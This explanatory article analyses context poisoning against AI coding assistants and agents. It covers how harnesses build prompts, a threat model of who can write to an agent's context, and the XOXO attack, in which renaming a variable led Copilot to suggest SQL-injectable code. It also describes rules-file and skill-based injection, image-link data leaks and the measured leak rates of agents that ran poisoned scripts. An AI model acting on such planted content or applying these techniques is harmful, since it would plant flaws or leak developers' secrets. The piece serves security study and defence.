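# Poisoned context in AI coding tools: the threat model, the blame, and the records that could settle it

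## How coding tools choose what the model reads

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a large language model to write, edit or explain code. Some are assistants, which suggest code at the cursor or in a chat panel for a developer to accept or reject. Others are agents, which also run commands and edit files. Among the best known are GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all of which now work as agents.

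The model in an AI coding tool has no information about a particular project until the tool supplies some of it. Everything the model reads before it answers is called its context. Most of this is material the developer didn't type, such as source files that colleagues wrote, documentation, bug reports and web pages. Someone who can alter that material can poison the context, which means changing it to try to influence what the model produces, for example so that it writes code with a security hole. If a developer accepts and commits that code, the project's version history (the log, usually kept in Git, of who changed which line) attributes it to them. Whether anyone can reconstruct what happened depends on how the altered material reached the model.

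### One request, from keystroke to answer

A language model takes in a single sequence of text and continues it. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It builds the sequence, runs tools and asks for approvals.

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied the simplest kind of assistant. When the developer types code or asks a question, the assistant gathers code from around the project, sends it to the model together with the query, and returns the reply. Inline suggestions repeat this cycle as the developer types, while a chat panel runs it only when the developer asks a question.

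Coding tools combine the developer's task with code from the project using a fixed template. Štorek and colleagues wrote one for their experiments to imitate what assistants do. It presents three functions from the same project, then the task, then a request to match the functions' naming and style and to reuse them where possible. The developer's task fills only one of the template's four blanks, while other people's code can fill the rest, and the model is instructed to imitate that code.

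An agent repeats the cycle many times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through OpenAI's Codex, which Bolin works on. When a developer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file, the harness builds a package with general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and a list of messages. Before the developer's request, it inserts up to four messages of its own: the permissions that apply to shell commands, any extra instructions from a settings file, "user instructions" from several other places, and the current folder and shell. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give its content. OpenAI's server then flattens the package into one prompt.

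The model first replies with a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary message for the developer, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so whatever the agent reads early is still there when it writes code later.

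Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session with illustrative token counts (a token is a word or a piece of one). Before the developer types anything, Claude Code has loaded about 7,850 tokens, including the system prompt, notes from earlier sessions and two instruction files. The developer's request to fix a login bug adds only 45 tokens. The agent then reads four source files, which add another 6,900. For each one, the terminal shows a single line such as "Read auth.ts", without the file's contents.

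A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness keeps a long session going by replacing its history with a summary, a step called compaction. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary keeps the requests and important code snippets but leaves out the full tool outputs. Codex's replacement for the history includes an encrypted item, which doesn't show developers what is still in the model's context.

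### How material gets in

VS Code, the Microsoft editor in which many people use Copilot, can automatically add the active file or the selected text to the model's context. Whether it does so depends on the interface and the settings, according to Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents*. In the window for managing agents, for instance, this is off by default. Files listed in a project's `.gitignore` are normally left out of searches, but this exclusion doesn't apply to a file the developer has open.

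A tool can search by meaning to find code elsewhere in the project. Cursor's documentation page *Semantic & agentic search*, as it stood in May 2026, explains the usual method. The tool splits the code into chunks, such as functions and classes, and a separate model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The same model converts the question into an embedding, and the search returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings. A search about authentication can therefore return a file that doesn't contain that word.

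Retrieval-augmented code generation is the general name for fetching examples or documents from a collection and adding them to the prompt. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write it as three steps, for a query $q$ and a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of snippets, patches and documents:

$$\mathcal{R}_q = \text{Retrieve}(q, \mathcal{C}, K), \qquad E_q = \text{Rerank}(q, \mathcal{R}_q, k), \qquad y = \text{LLM}(q, E_q)$$

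The embedding search comes first and returns the $K$ closest candidates, which is called "top-K retrieval". It is fast but fairly crude, because it compares embeddings that the tool computed separately. Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a second model that looks at the query and each candidate together and keeps the best $k$. Only those go into the prompt, and the output $y$ depends on them as well as on the query. Both steps select snippets only by relevance, with no term for who wrote them, so a stranger's code in $\mathcal{C}$ is ranked the same way as a colleague's.

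An agent can also run its own searches. Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace* gives the example of adding error handling to a payment service. The agent might search for payment code by meaning, use grep (a search for exact strings or patterns) to find how the project already handles errors, trace which functions call the payment code, and then read the relevant files. Every match from a text search enters the context, even if the agent never opens the file it came from. Copilot's agents can also search other GitHub repositories, for example to learn how a library works, so the context may include code from a project the developer has never opened.

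GitHub (2026) extended semantic indexing to all workspaces in Copilot's April releases, while Cursor dropped it the same year. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, dates the removal of semantic search from the agent's capabilities to July 8. When a forum user, Alphayellowcat, asked about the change in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff replied that models had become so good with grep that the embedding search no longer helped meaningfully. Cursor's agents now rely on a fast local grep and ordinary file reads. Some users in the thread doubted the staff's claim, since grep needs a word to start from and a badly named function may not contain the right one. Staff replied that the agent tries several candidate words in parallel.

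In another thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, Cursor says that it defines the agent's tools on its own side and changes them over time. It also says that asking the model which tools it has is unreliable because models often get the list wrong. The files that could have reached the model therefore depend on how the vendor had set up the tool that day, which makes a bad output harder to investigate months later.

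Some files exist mainly for agents to read. The most common is AGENTS.md, a text file of standing guidance such as build commands and coding conventions. InfoQ (2026) lists it as part of Codex's input. Claude Code loads its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, in every session, but can read AGENTS.md instead. Copilot has custom instructions for the same purpose. A project's instruction file usually sits in the repository so that the whole team gets the same text. Claude Code also supports smaller rule files that load when the agent reads something in a matching folder, and the terminal again shows the rule's name but not its content.

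The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a coding tool to outside services, such as an issue tracker or, in Bolin's example, a source of weather alerts. The operator of an MCP server supplies a list of tools with names and descriptions, which the harness makes available to the model. When the model calls a tool, the result goes into the context. The operator therefore controls both the descriptions and the results, and can change the list during a session. Copilot, Claude Code and Codex all support MCP. Connecting a service doesn't load all its data. In Copilot, results enter the context when an agent retrieves them, and Claude Code by default holds back the full tool definitions until the model needs them. GitHub's MCP server gives agents access to issues and pull requests, which on a public project may come from anyone with an account.

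Web pages enter the model's context in a similar way. Claude Code can search the web, Codex can give the model a web search tool (though Bolin's sample configuration has external access switched off), and a Copilot user can attach a page to a request.

Memory features carry text from one session into another. Claude Code saves notes on topics such as build commands and past mistakes, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session. Copilot can store preferences and project facts and retrieve them later. A misleading page that an agent read last week could in principle still affect it through such a note, even though the page itself is not in the current context.

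Subagents make it even harder to tell what shaped the model's output. An agent can delegate a task to a subagent, which works in a separate context and reports back. In Anthropic's simulated session, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main session then uses that result, but its context never contains the files.

### What seven assistants sent in 2025

While preparing an attack that works by renaming variables, Štorek and colleagues checked what coding assistants actually sent instead of relying on vendors' documentation. Their 2025 survey covered GitHub Copilot, Sourcegraph's Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. They carried out various coding tasks with each assistant while routing its network traffic through mitmproxy, a program that records what passes between an application and a server. They captured the prompts, including the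 gathered context, and in many cases the settings.

All seven assistants used code from the file the developer was editing, and all except Continue also used other files in the project. Only Copilot and Cody took code from other projects. The additional material came mostly from other open files and from chat history, so with Copilot and Cody, code from an unrelated project open in another tab could end up in the prompt.

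Where the researchers could recover the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, it was between 0 and 0.2. At that level, the same prompt tends to produce much the same answer. This helps an attacker get a reliable effect, and it helps an investigator reproduce that effect if they still have the prompt.

In 2025, none of the seven assistants let users view, limit or log the gathered context, or connect it with a particular query. Štorek and colleagues attribute this mainly to performance and storage overhead. Developers could add files by hand, but they couldn't use the same controls to keep a file out.

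This result is now partly out of date. Microsoft documents settings that exclude files from Copilot's searches, Cursor's staff confirm that its agent respects ignore files, and some tools keep session logs. Interception also shows only what an assistant sent during the researchers' tasks, so failing to find a source is weaker evidence than finding one. The survey covered what assistants gather automatically, whereas current agents find much of their material through their own searches, and what they read can differ between requests. The 2025 table is best read as a minimum for what these tools could pull in.

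### Why the model cannot tell who wrote what

Git can identify who last changed any committed line in a repository, but almost none of this information reaches the model, because a harness that reads a file gets only the text. An agent with a terminal could run `git blame` to look up the author, but that takes an extra step. Štorek and colleagues found that assistants combined the code they gathered into a single request to the model, with nothing to distinguish a trusted contributor's work from anyone else's.

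Message roles come closest to showing where text came from, but they are coarse. Codex sends its collected "user instructions" under the user role, the same role as the developer's typed request. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, describes a similar arrangement in assistants that let people attach a file or web address, where the attached material goes in a message before the developer's own, also under the user role. Codex does mark tool results separately, but the marking is the same whether the project's founder or a stranger wrote the file.

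Models respect roles only because they have been trained to. OpenAI assigns an authority level to each instruction and directs its models to put higher levels first when instructions conflict. Nothing in the model enforces this the way an operating system enforces file permissions, and the role markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in December 2025 that a model predicts the next token from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can try to add one by training the model to favour instructions or by highlighting which parts of the text are data.

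*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers evidence of how a model assigns roles to text. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, three versions of a short conversation about growing tomatoes: one with correct role tags, one with no tags, and one with everything in user tags. They used probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to measure which role the model assigned to each token. Text that sounded like an assistant produced the same internal representation as random text inside assistant tags. When the style and the tags disagreed, the role the model assigned clearly followed the style.

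That demonstration used one conversation and a fairly small model, and a larger model with better training may follow the role tags more reliably. The tags would still not be enough to identify who wrote the text, because they only record which slot the harness put it in. The user slot can hold both the developer's request and an instruction file that anyone on the team may have edited.

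## The threat model: who can change what the tool reads

A coding tool's model can't reliably tell who wrote its context, so it matters who can write there. Security engineers use a threat model for such questions, which is a structured account of how someone could abuse a system. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a clear description of a threat includes the attacker, the conditions the attack depends on, what the attacker does, and the consequences for users and assets. An asset is anything of value that needs protection.

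### Assets, attackers and success

The main assets are the code, the developer's machine and accounts, and private data such as passwords and unpublished source code. Gumbley and Ryan warn in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that a misled assistant can open a route from one laptop into production systems, because developers need broad permissions to do their work. Version history is also an asset, because an attacker who gets a flaw committed under someone else's name can mislead the team about who introduced it.

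The attacker is anyone who can alter something the tool will read. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of existing research, assumes that the attacker can't edit the agent's system prompt directly, intercept messages between the user and the agent, or access the user's machine except through the agent. Someone who could do those things would rarely need to mislead a model.

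Experiments differ widely in how much the attacker is assumed to know. In Štorek and colleagues' study, the attacker knows which part of the code the victim is working on and which assistant or model they use, and can work out which files the assistant will fetch. The researchers consider this realistic because issue trackers and commit history often reveal such information. The attacker in *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) knows much less. They can change any file in a repository, but don't know what task the user will set, how the user will word it or how the user's computer is set up. Such an attack can be a serious threat even if it usually fails, because one poisoned file in a popular project exposes everyone who opens the project to the attack.

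Definitions of success vary just as much. When Štorek and colleagues try to plant a vulnerability, they count an attempt as successful only if the model's code passes every functional test and fails at least one security test. Zhu and colleagues count one as successful if a secret they hid on the test machine reaches a server they control. An attack success rate of 50% would therefore mean different things in the two studies.

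### Origins and trust boundaries

The origin of a piece of context is the person, account or source it came from. One file can have many origins, since different people may write different lines. The account in the commit log may not identify who actually wrote a line, for instance if someone has stolen a maintainer's password.

A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted origin enters a more trusted process. Microsoft draws it as a line between areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, and advises engineers to consider validating or blocking data that crosses it. Swiderski and Snyder's *Threat Modeling* (2004) used the term "privilege boundaries", according to the blog Shostack + Friends. That older term suits coding tools well, because the danger comes from a process that can do more than the person who wrote the text it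 receives.

Suppose a stranger files a bug report on a public project and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The report crosses a trust boundary when the harness adds it to the context of an agent that holds the developer's permissions. If the agent then writes code and the developer commits it, the stranger's influence crosses a second boundary, into the project. Many teams have a human reviewer at the second boundary but often have no check at the first.

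### Who can write to the context

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, also warns about error messages, packages' change logs and comments on pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject). The access an attacker needs ranges from a free account to the trust of a whole team.

| Attacker's position | Access it takes | Channel it reaches |
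|---|---|---|
| Colleague with commit rights | Permission to commit, or a hijacked account that has it | Source code, documentation and instruction files that other developers download |
| Outside contributor | An account and a pull request, which a maintainer must merge to reach everyone's copy | The same files after merging; before that, the context of any agent that reviews the request |
| Package author | Control of a package that the project uses or is likely to adopt | The package's code, README, change log and error messages, if the tool reads them |
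| Publisher of a public code collection | An account on a code-hosting site or marketplace | Examples that the tool retrieves, and rules files that developers copy into their own projects |
| Person filing an issue | On a public project, usually just an account | The issue's text and comments, once someone asks an agent to work on it |
| Owner of a web page | A website, or the ability to edit one | The page's text, when an agent fetches it or a user attaches it |
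| Maker of a plugin or skill | A published package or MCP server that the user chooses to install | Tool descriptions, tool results, skill instructions and sometimes scripts |

An outside contributor can sometimes attack an AI tool without getting anything merged, because some projects run review agents that automatically read each new pull request. OWASP warns that these agents can have access to the whole organisation's secrets.

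Skills give strangers unusually direct influence over an agent. A skill is a folder of natural-language instructions, and sometimes scripts, which the agent loads when they seem relevant to the task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. Once a user approves a skill, it can keep its permissions without asking again. The paper describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, and another in July that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys from developers' machines. Not every installation means a victim, but the numbers show that it isn't hard to persuade people to install something.

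Attackers can also move between positions. Zhu and colleagues mention malicious repositories that gain popularity through fake stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and trusted repositories that attackers poison after taking over a maintainer's account. After a takeover, an outsider looks like a colleague, and version history shows the attacker's changes under the maintainer's name.

### Insecure code, harmful actions and leaks

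Poisoned context can lead even an assistant that only makes suggestions to propose insecure code, which the developer may then accept. The harm comes later, when someone exploits the flaw, so the developer, the reviewers and the team's tests all have a chance to catch it first.

An agent can also do harm by acting, for example by running a command or installing a package. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests in which researchers loaded a poisoned rules file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands it ran. The attacker didn't need a script tailored to the victim's machine, because the assistant worked around errors and kept trying. If the developer has turned on automatic approval, nobody sees the command before it runs.

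The remaining outcome is a leak of private data. Leaks often involve an action too, but they may leave the repository unchanged, and then there is no commit to investigate. *Silent Egress* (2026) shows how a web page can lead an agent to send data out without the attacker specifying the network request. Even a chat panel can leak data if it displays images automatically. OWASP explains that the model's reply can contain an image link with private text in the web address, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker's server.

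Warnings may come too late to stop harmful actions or leaks. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs across 20 poisoned repositories. The planted secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the task was to fix a bug. Adding security rules made the agent more likely to warn the user but didn't significantly reduce leaks, often because the malicious script had already run.

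### The confused deputy

An agent that acts on a stranger's text uses the developer's permissions to do something the stranger couldn't. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges acts for someone with few.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, which destroyed the billing information.

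Hardy asked who was to blame and couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler got permission to write to its folder. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names wouldn't have solved this, because users had good reasons to write to other folders and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. To receive debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so users could only direct output to files they already had access to.

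*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition for language-model agents. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An agent that accesses $s_{target}$ for a user is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

In the paper's example, an employee who can't read the personnel database asks an agent that can for everyone's salary. Poisoned context doesn't quite fit this formula, because the developer usually has the permission and whoever wrote the text doesn't. To cover that case, the formula would need to replace $s_{user}$ with the text's origin, which a harness usually doesn't record.

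A deeper difference from Hardy's compiler is that the ambiguity in the classical problem, as *Silent Egress* explains it, is about whom the deputy serves, while with a language model it is about what the user wants. The model may mistake instructions on a web page for part of the request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage because they can't expect to remove the flaw.

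David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It would work, but an agent that had read a stranger's bug report could no longer run commands or push code, which is most of what a developer wants from it when fixing the bug.

Insecure suggestions fit the confused deputy model less neatly. An assistant that only suggests code can't commit anything, so it has no privilege to misuse. The confused deputy is instead the developer, who accepts the code and unknowingly uses their commit access for the attacker.

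### Three neighbouring problems

Poisoned training data affects what a model learns, so it can reach all of the model's users, whatever their projects contain. Poisoned context leaves the model unchanged, so removing the text and starting a fresh session normally removes the effect, unless a memory note has preserved it. An investigator can also rerun a prompt without one file far more easily than retrain a model without one example.

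An ordinary malicious commit contains the harmful code itself. It affects anyone who runs it, with or without an AI tool, and version history shows which account added it. Some experiments on coding agents use attacks close to this. Zhu and colleagues put malicious scripts into test and configuration files, so a developer who ran those tests by hand would probably have leaked the secret as well. Their results are good evidence that agents run untrusted code without checking it, but weaker evidence that text can mislead a model.

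Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. OWASP describes how attackers look for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. This works without anyone altering the context. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack that does alter it. The attacker publishes a malicious package and a poisoned rules file that contains an instruction to import that package whenever a task would normally call for a particular legitimate one. The attacker doesn't need to know which agent or model the victim uses.

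### Why not commit the vulnerability directly?

In Štorek and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has commit rights. The obvious objection is that anyone who can commit a harmless change could commit a vulnerability directly, without having to mislead a model.

Code review partly explains why an attacker would poison the context instead of inserting a flaw directly. The attacker's edits don't change what the program does, so they look natural to a reviewer and pass automated tests. In a demonstration against GitHub Copilot, the edit only renamed a variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`, after which Copilot suggested code that let users tamper with database queries. (The researchers reported this to GitHub and believe that the specific attack no longer works.) The victim's insecure code also has to pass review, which weakens this explanation. But the attacker may still gain something,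 because reviewers may trust the victim more and the flaws in these experiments were typically missing checks, which are harder to spot than suspicious lines.

A better reason for an insider to poison the context is deniability. A developer who commits a vulnerability directly can call it an honest mistake, but a second or third such mistake under their name would look bad. With poisoned context, the attacker commits only a harmless rename, and the victim commits the flaw. Štorek and colleagues see this as the main advantage the coding tool gives a malicious insider. The deniability depends on nobody having kept the prompt. With a copy, an investigator could undo the rename, run the prompt again and see whether the flaw disappears.

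The objection also doesn't apply to attackers who can't commit code. Someone who files an issue or owns a web page can't change the code directly, but a coding tool that reads the issue or page gives them a way to change it.

An attacker may not need to poison a coding tool's context. If a project merges changes without review, committing malicious code directly is simpler and more reliable than poisoning the context. An attacker with a hijacked account can already hide behind someone else's name. Package authors and skill makers can often include a script that runs on the victim's machine, so they may not need to influence the model.

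Poisoning by harmless edits is also hard work. Štorek and colleagues' search for a working edit took thousands of model queries on average for each vulnerability, and the attacker has to be able to reproduce the victim's context. *NameTrap* (2026) found that misleading names can still steer current agents towards insecure code, but not reliably. Poisoned context therefore makes most sense for an insider when the project has real review and the insider wants to keep their position afterwards.

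### Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy

Maloyan and Namiot drew on 78 sources to classify attacks along three dimensions. The first is delivery, which can be direct through the user's input, indirect through material such as repository files and web pages, or through a protocol such as MCP. The second is modality, which can be explicit text, the meaning of code (where they place Štorek and colleagues' renamed variables), or images and sound. The third is propagation. An attack may work once, persist by changing settings or memory, or spread to other repositories and agents. For example, a rules file containing an instruction to switch off an agent's approval prompts is indirect, textual and persistent.

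Maloyan and Namiot also name four trust boundaries that a coding agent should maintain. The user's instructions should outrank outside content, the agent should treat tool responses as untrusted data, one tool shouldn't influence another, and past sessions shouldn't affect the security of the current one. According to their survey, 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one of these boundaries. It's unclear what this figure is based on, since they ran no replication experiments and their platform comparison covers only five platforms.

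The taxonomy is useful for describing how an attack works, but less useful for working out who could have carried it out. It defines three levels of attacker: people who can post content, people who can also publish tools, and people who can also interfere with network traffic. None of them has access to private repositories, so the malicious colleague in Štorek and colleagues' study doesn't fit any level, even though the taxonomy includes that study's attack.

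Maloyan and Namiot's most striking claim, made in their survey's abstract, is that most of 18 defences achieve less than 50% mitigation against sophisticated adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to beat a particular defence. But they count 12 defences in the introduction, and they don't define mitigation. Their only table of results under adaptive attack has six rows, in which between 78% and 93% of attacks get through.

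They credit that table to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences, but several entries don't match the paper. Two of the table's six defences, TaskTracker and Instruction Detection, aren't among the 12. The table gives 89% for PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, but the highest rate in the paper's automated tests was 71%. The table gives 78% for Google's Model Armor, but the paper reports up to 90%.

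The original data still support the general claim. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to propose and refine attacks, and counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts made the agent carry out the attacker's task. With no added defence, these attacks broke 75% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. If mitigation means the proportional reduction in that rate, none of the seven add-on defences reached 50% with any of the four models. The best result was PIGuard with Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered the rate from 100% to 61%.

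StruQ trains models to keep instructions and data apart. Maloyan and Namiot's survey lists it among promising defences, with an attack success rate below 2%, but that figure comes from attacks without any optimisation. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack, which tried to make the model print a chosen phrase, succeeded in every case they tested.

None of these tests involved a coding tool. The agents handled tasks such as email, travel and workplace chat. Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, which is a different problem. Attackers could also make hundreds of attempts with feedback against a popular coding tool, because anyone can install one and practise on their own copy.

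Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The evidence for "less than 50%" therefore covers filters, warnings in the prompt and special training, but not designs that restrict what a misled agent can do.

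## Code that misleads the model without instructing it

If poisoned context is only code, it contains no injected instructions for a filter to detect, but it can still change what a model writes. An attacker can plant vulnerable code for the model to copy, or make an edit to the project that is harmless in itself but shifts the model's answer. An investigator who searches the sources may find planted code because it contains the flaw, but after a harmless edit, the flaw is only in the code the model wrote.

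### One renamed variable in Copilot

Štorek and colleagues use the name Cross-Origin Context Poisoning, or XOXO, for poisoning by harmless edits. They demonstrated it on GitHub Copilot in VS Code, with a small web application built in Django, a Python framework. The application stores poll questions in a database, and the victim wants to let visitors search them. Because of how Django projects are organised, the attacker expects the victim to write this feature in `views.py`, and knows that Copilot adds the whole file to its context.

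The project contains the line `USE_RAW_QUERIES = True`. A raw query is one that the programmer writes directly in SQL, the standard database language, instead of leaving it to Django. The attacker renames the variable to `RAW_QUERIES` and changes nothing else. The victim later types the name of a new class and a one-line description, and Copilot completes it. In shortened form, its suggestion changed like this:

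```python
# before the rename
Question.objects.raw("... LIKE %s", [f"%{search_query}%"])

# after the rename
Question.objects.raw(f"... LIKE '%{search_query}%'")
```

The first version sends the visitor's search text separately from the query, so the database treats it only as text to look for. The second pastes the search text into the query itself, so a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the search text early and add database commands. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is one of the best known in web software.

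When the researchers repeated the test in several sessions, Copilot consistently wrote the vulnerable version after the rename. The flaw appeared only when the context was poisoned. The attack still worked when they moved the variable to another file and imported it. Copilot's AI-based filter, added in February 2023 to block insecure suggestions, didn't block this one. The researchers confirmed the attack on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243, before GitHub fixed it.

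This is good evidence that the rename caused the flaw, because nothing else changed. We can't infer much from it about how often renames cause flaws, since the researchers found this one through earlier experiments and don't report how many names they tried. It's also unclear why dropping "USE_" mattered. Štorek and colleagues attribute it to models' inconsistent handling of equivalent code, but that mostly restates the problem.

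### Searching for a harmful name

The researchers wrote a search program, Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), to find such renames automatically. It replaces the names of functions, parameters, variables and class members with names from a large collection of Python code. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the model's interface must report the probability of each token in the answer.

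GCGS uses those probabilities to calculate a confidence score. For a context $c$ and an answer whose $n$ tokens had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is the mean log-probability per token:

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The score is about −0.34. If a rename changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score falls to about −0.61. Earlier research found that models tend to be more confident when their answers are correct, so a rename that lowers the score may be moving the model away from its correct answer.

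Štorek and colleagues found that these changes compound. If two renames $g_i$ and $g_j$ each lower the model's confidence, applying both tends to lower it further than either does alone:

$$\alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(c)) \le \min\big(\alpha(g_i(c)),\ \alpha(g_j(c))\big)$$

The test used sampled pairs of renames, two sets of programming tasks and several open models. The p-values were consistently below $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$, so the average tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance, though individual pairs can go against it.

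The search begins with a random sample of renames. It tries each one alone, runs the model on the task, and records the confidence score. If any rename produces a bad answer, the search stops. Otherwise, it combines the renames one by one in order of confidence, lowest first, and checks the model's answer after each addition. If no combination works, it draws a new sample and repeats the process, up to a query limit.

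Repeated attempts mattered more than this guidance. The researchers also ran an unguided search that only tries single renames, and GCGS beat it by at most 8.79 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so they used only the unguided search on that model. It still turned 92% of the model's correct answers on one benchmark into wrong ones, each time by changing a single name.

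### What the XOXO success rates mean

The main experiments tested GPT 4.1 (April 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024) and six smaller open models. Each prompt contained a programming task and three functions chosen at random from the same benchmark, and the search changed names in those functions. The researchers set the temperature to 0.

Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, contain short, self-contained Python tasks. An attack on these tasks succeeded if it turned a correct answer into one that failed at least one test. The third, CWEval, also has security tests, and an attack succeeded there only if the model's code still worked but became vulnerable. The average success rate was 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. The paper's headline figure of 73.20% is the mean over the three benchmarks, two of which measure bugs.

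| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval | Average queries per vulnerability search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (unguided search) | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% | 5,839 |

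The vulnerability results come from very few tasks. Before the attack, the models solved between 36% and 52% of the CWEval tasks, and all of these rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of 25 tasks. Only tasks that a model had originally solved counted as targets, so GPT 4.1's 50% would be six tasks out of 12, and Claude's 40% four out of 10.

The bug results come from hundreds of tasks, but some of the bugs are minor. In one example, Claude had to write a function that returns the derivative of a polynomial as a list of coefficients. After the attack, its code returned `[0]` for a polynomial with a single coefficient, which failed the tests. The derivative of a constant is zero, so a careful programmer might have written the same thing. Small errors can still matter, and they are hard to notice. For 48.72% of HumanEval+ tasks, at least one of the attacked models wrote faulty code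 that passed more than 90% of the tests.

A 50% success rate means that the search eventually found a harmful rename for half of the tasks, not that half of all renames do harm. With GPT 4.1, the vulnerability searches took 4,144 queries on average and half of the searches succeeded, so there were roughly 8,300 queries for each harmful rename found. Bugs were much easier to cause. Claude's correct answers on MBPP+ broke after about 75 queries on average, so an innocent rename could sometimes break an answer too, and a rename that came before a bug is not good evidence of malice.

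Each search used one fixed set of three functions, and Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a rename found in one context may not work in another. The Copilot attack still worked after a change of file, but what an agent reads can vary between requests.

The researchers argue that their results are conservative, partly because the attack gets easier at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, the vulnerability rate for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rose from 28% to 83%. I don't think this comparison supports their argument. A model's answers vary from run to run at temperature 1, so a search that continues until it gets a vulnerable answer will sometimes succeed by luck. That doesn't help the attacker, who needs the flaw to appear on the victim's machine.

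All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current ones. Within the Qwen family, the larger model was clearly harder to attack. *NameTrap* (2026) found that misleading names steer current agents only unreliably, which also suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

### A safety check that disappears

The three vulnerable answers that Štorek and colleagues examine in detail contain no suspicious code. They simply lack a protection that the model had included before. In one of them, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that stores information from a user's request in an HTTP response header. Headers are lines of settings that a web server sends along with a page, and a line break marks the end of each one. A user whose text contains a line break could therefore add headers of their own. With the original context, GPT 4.1 included a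 check for this:

```python
if '\r' in info_content or '\n' in info_content:
    return header
```

If the user's text contains either line-break character, the function leaves the headers unchanged. The search then renamed one function in the context from `get_welcome_message` to `configuredtargets`. That function writes a greeting for a web page and has nothing to do with headers. GPT 4.1's new answer still worked for ordinary input, but it no longer included the line-break check or two checks on the input's type.

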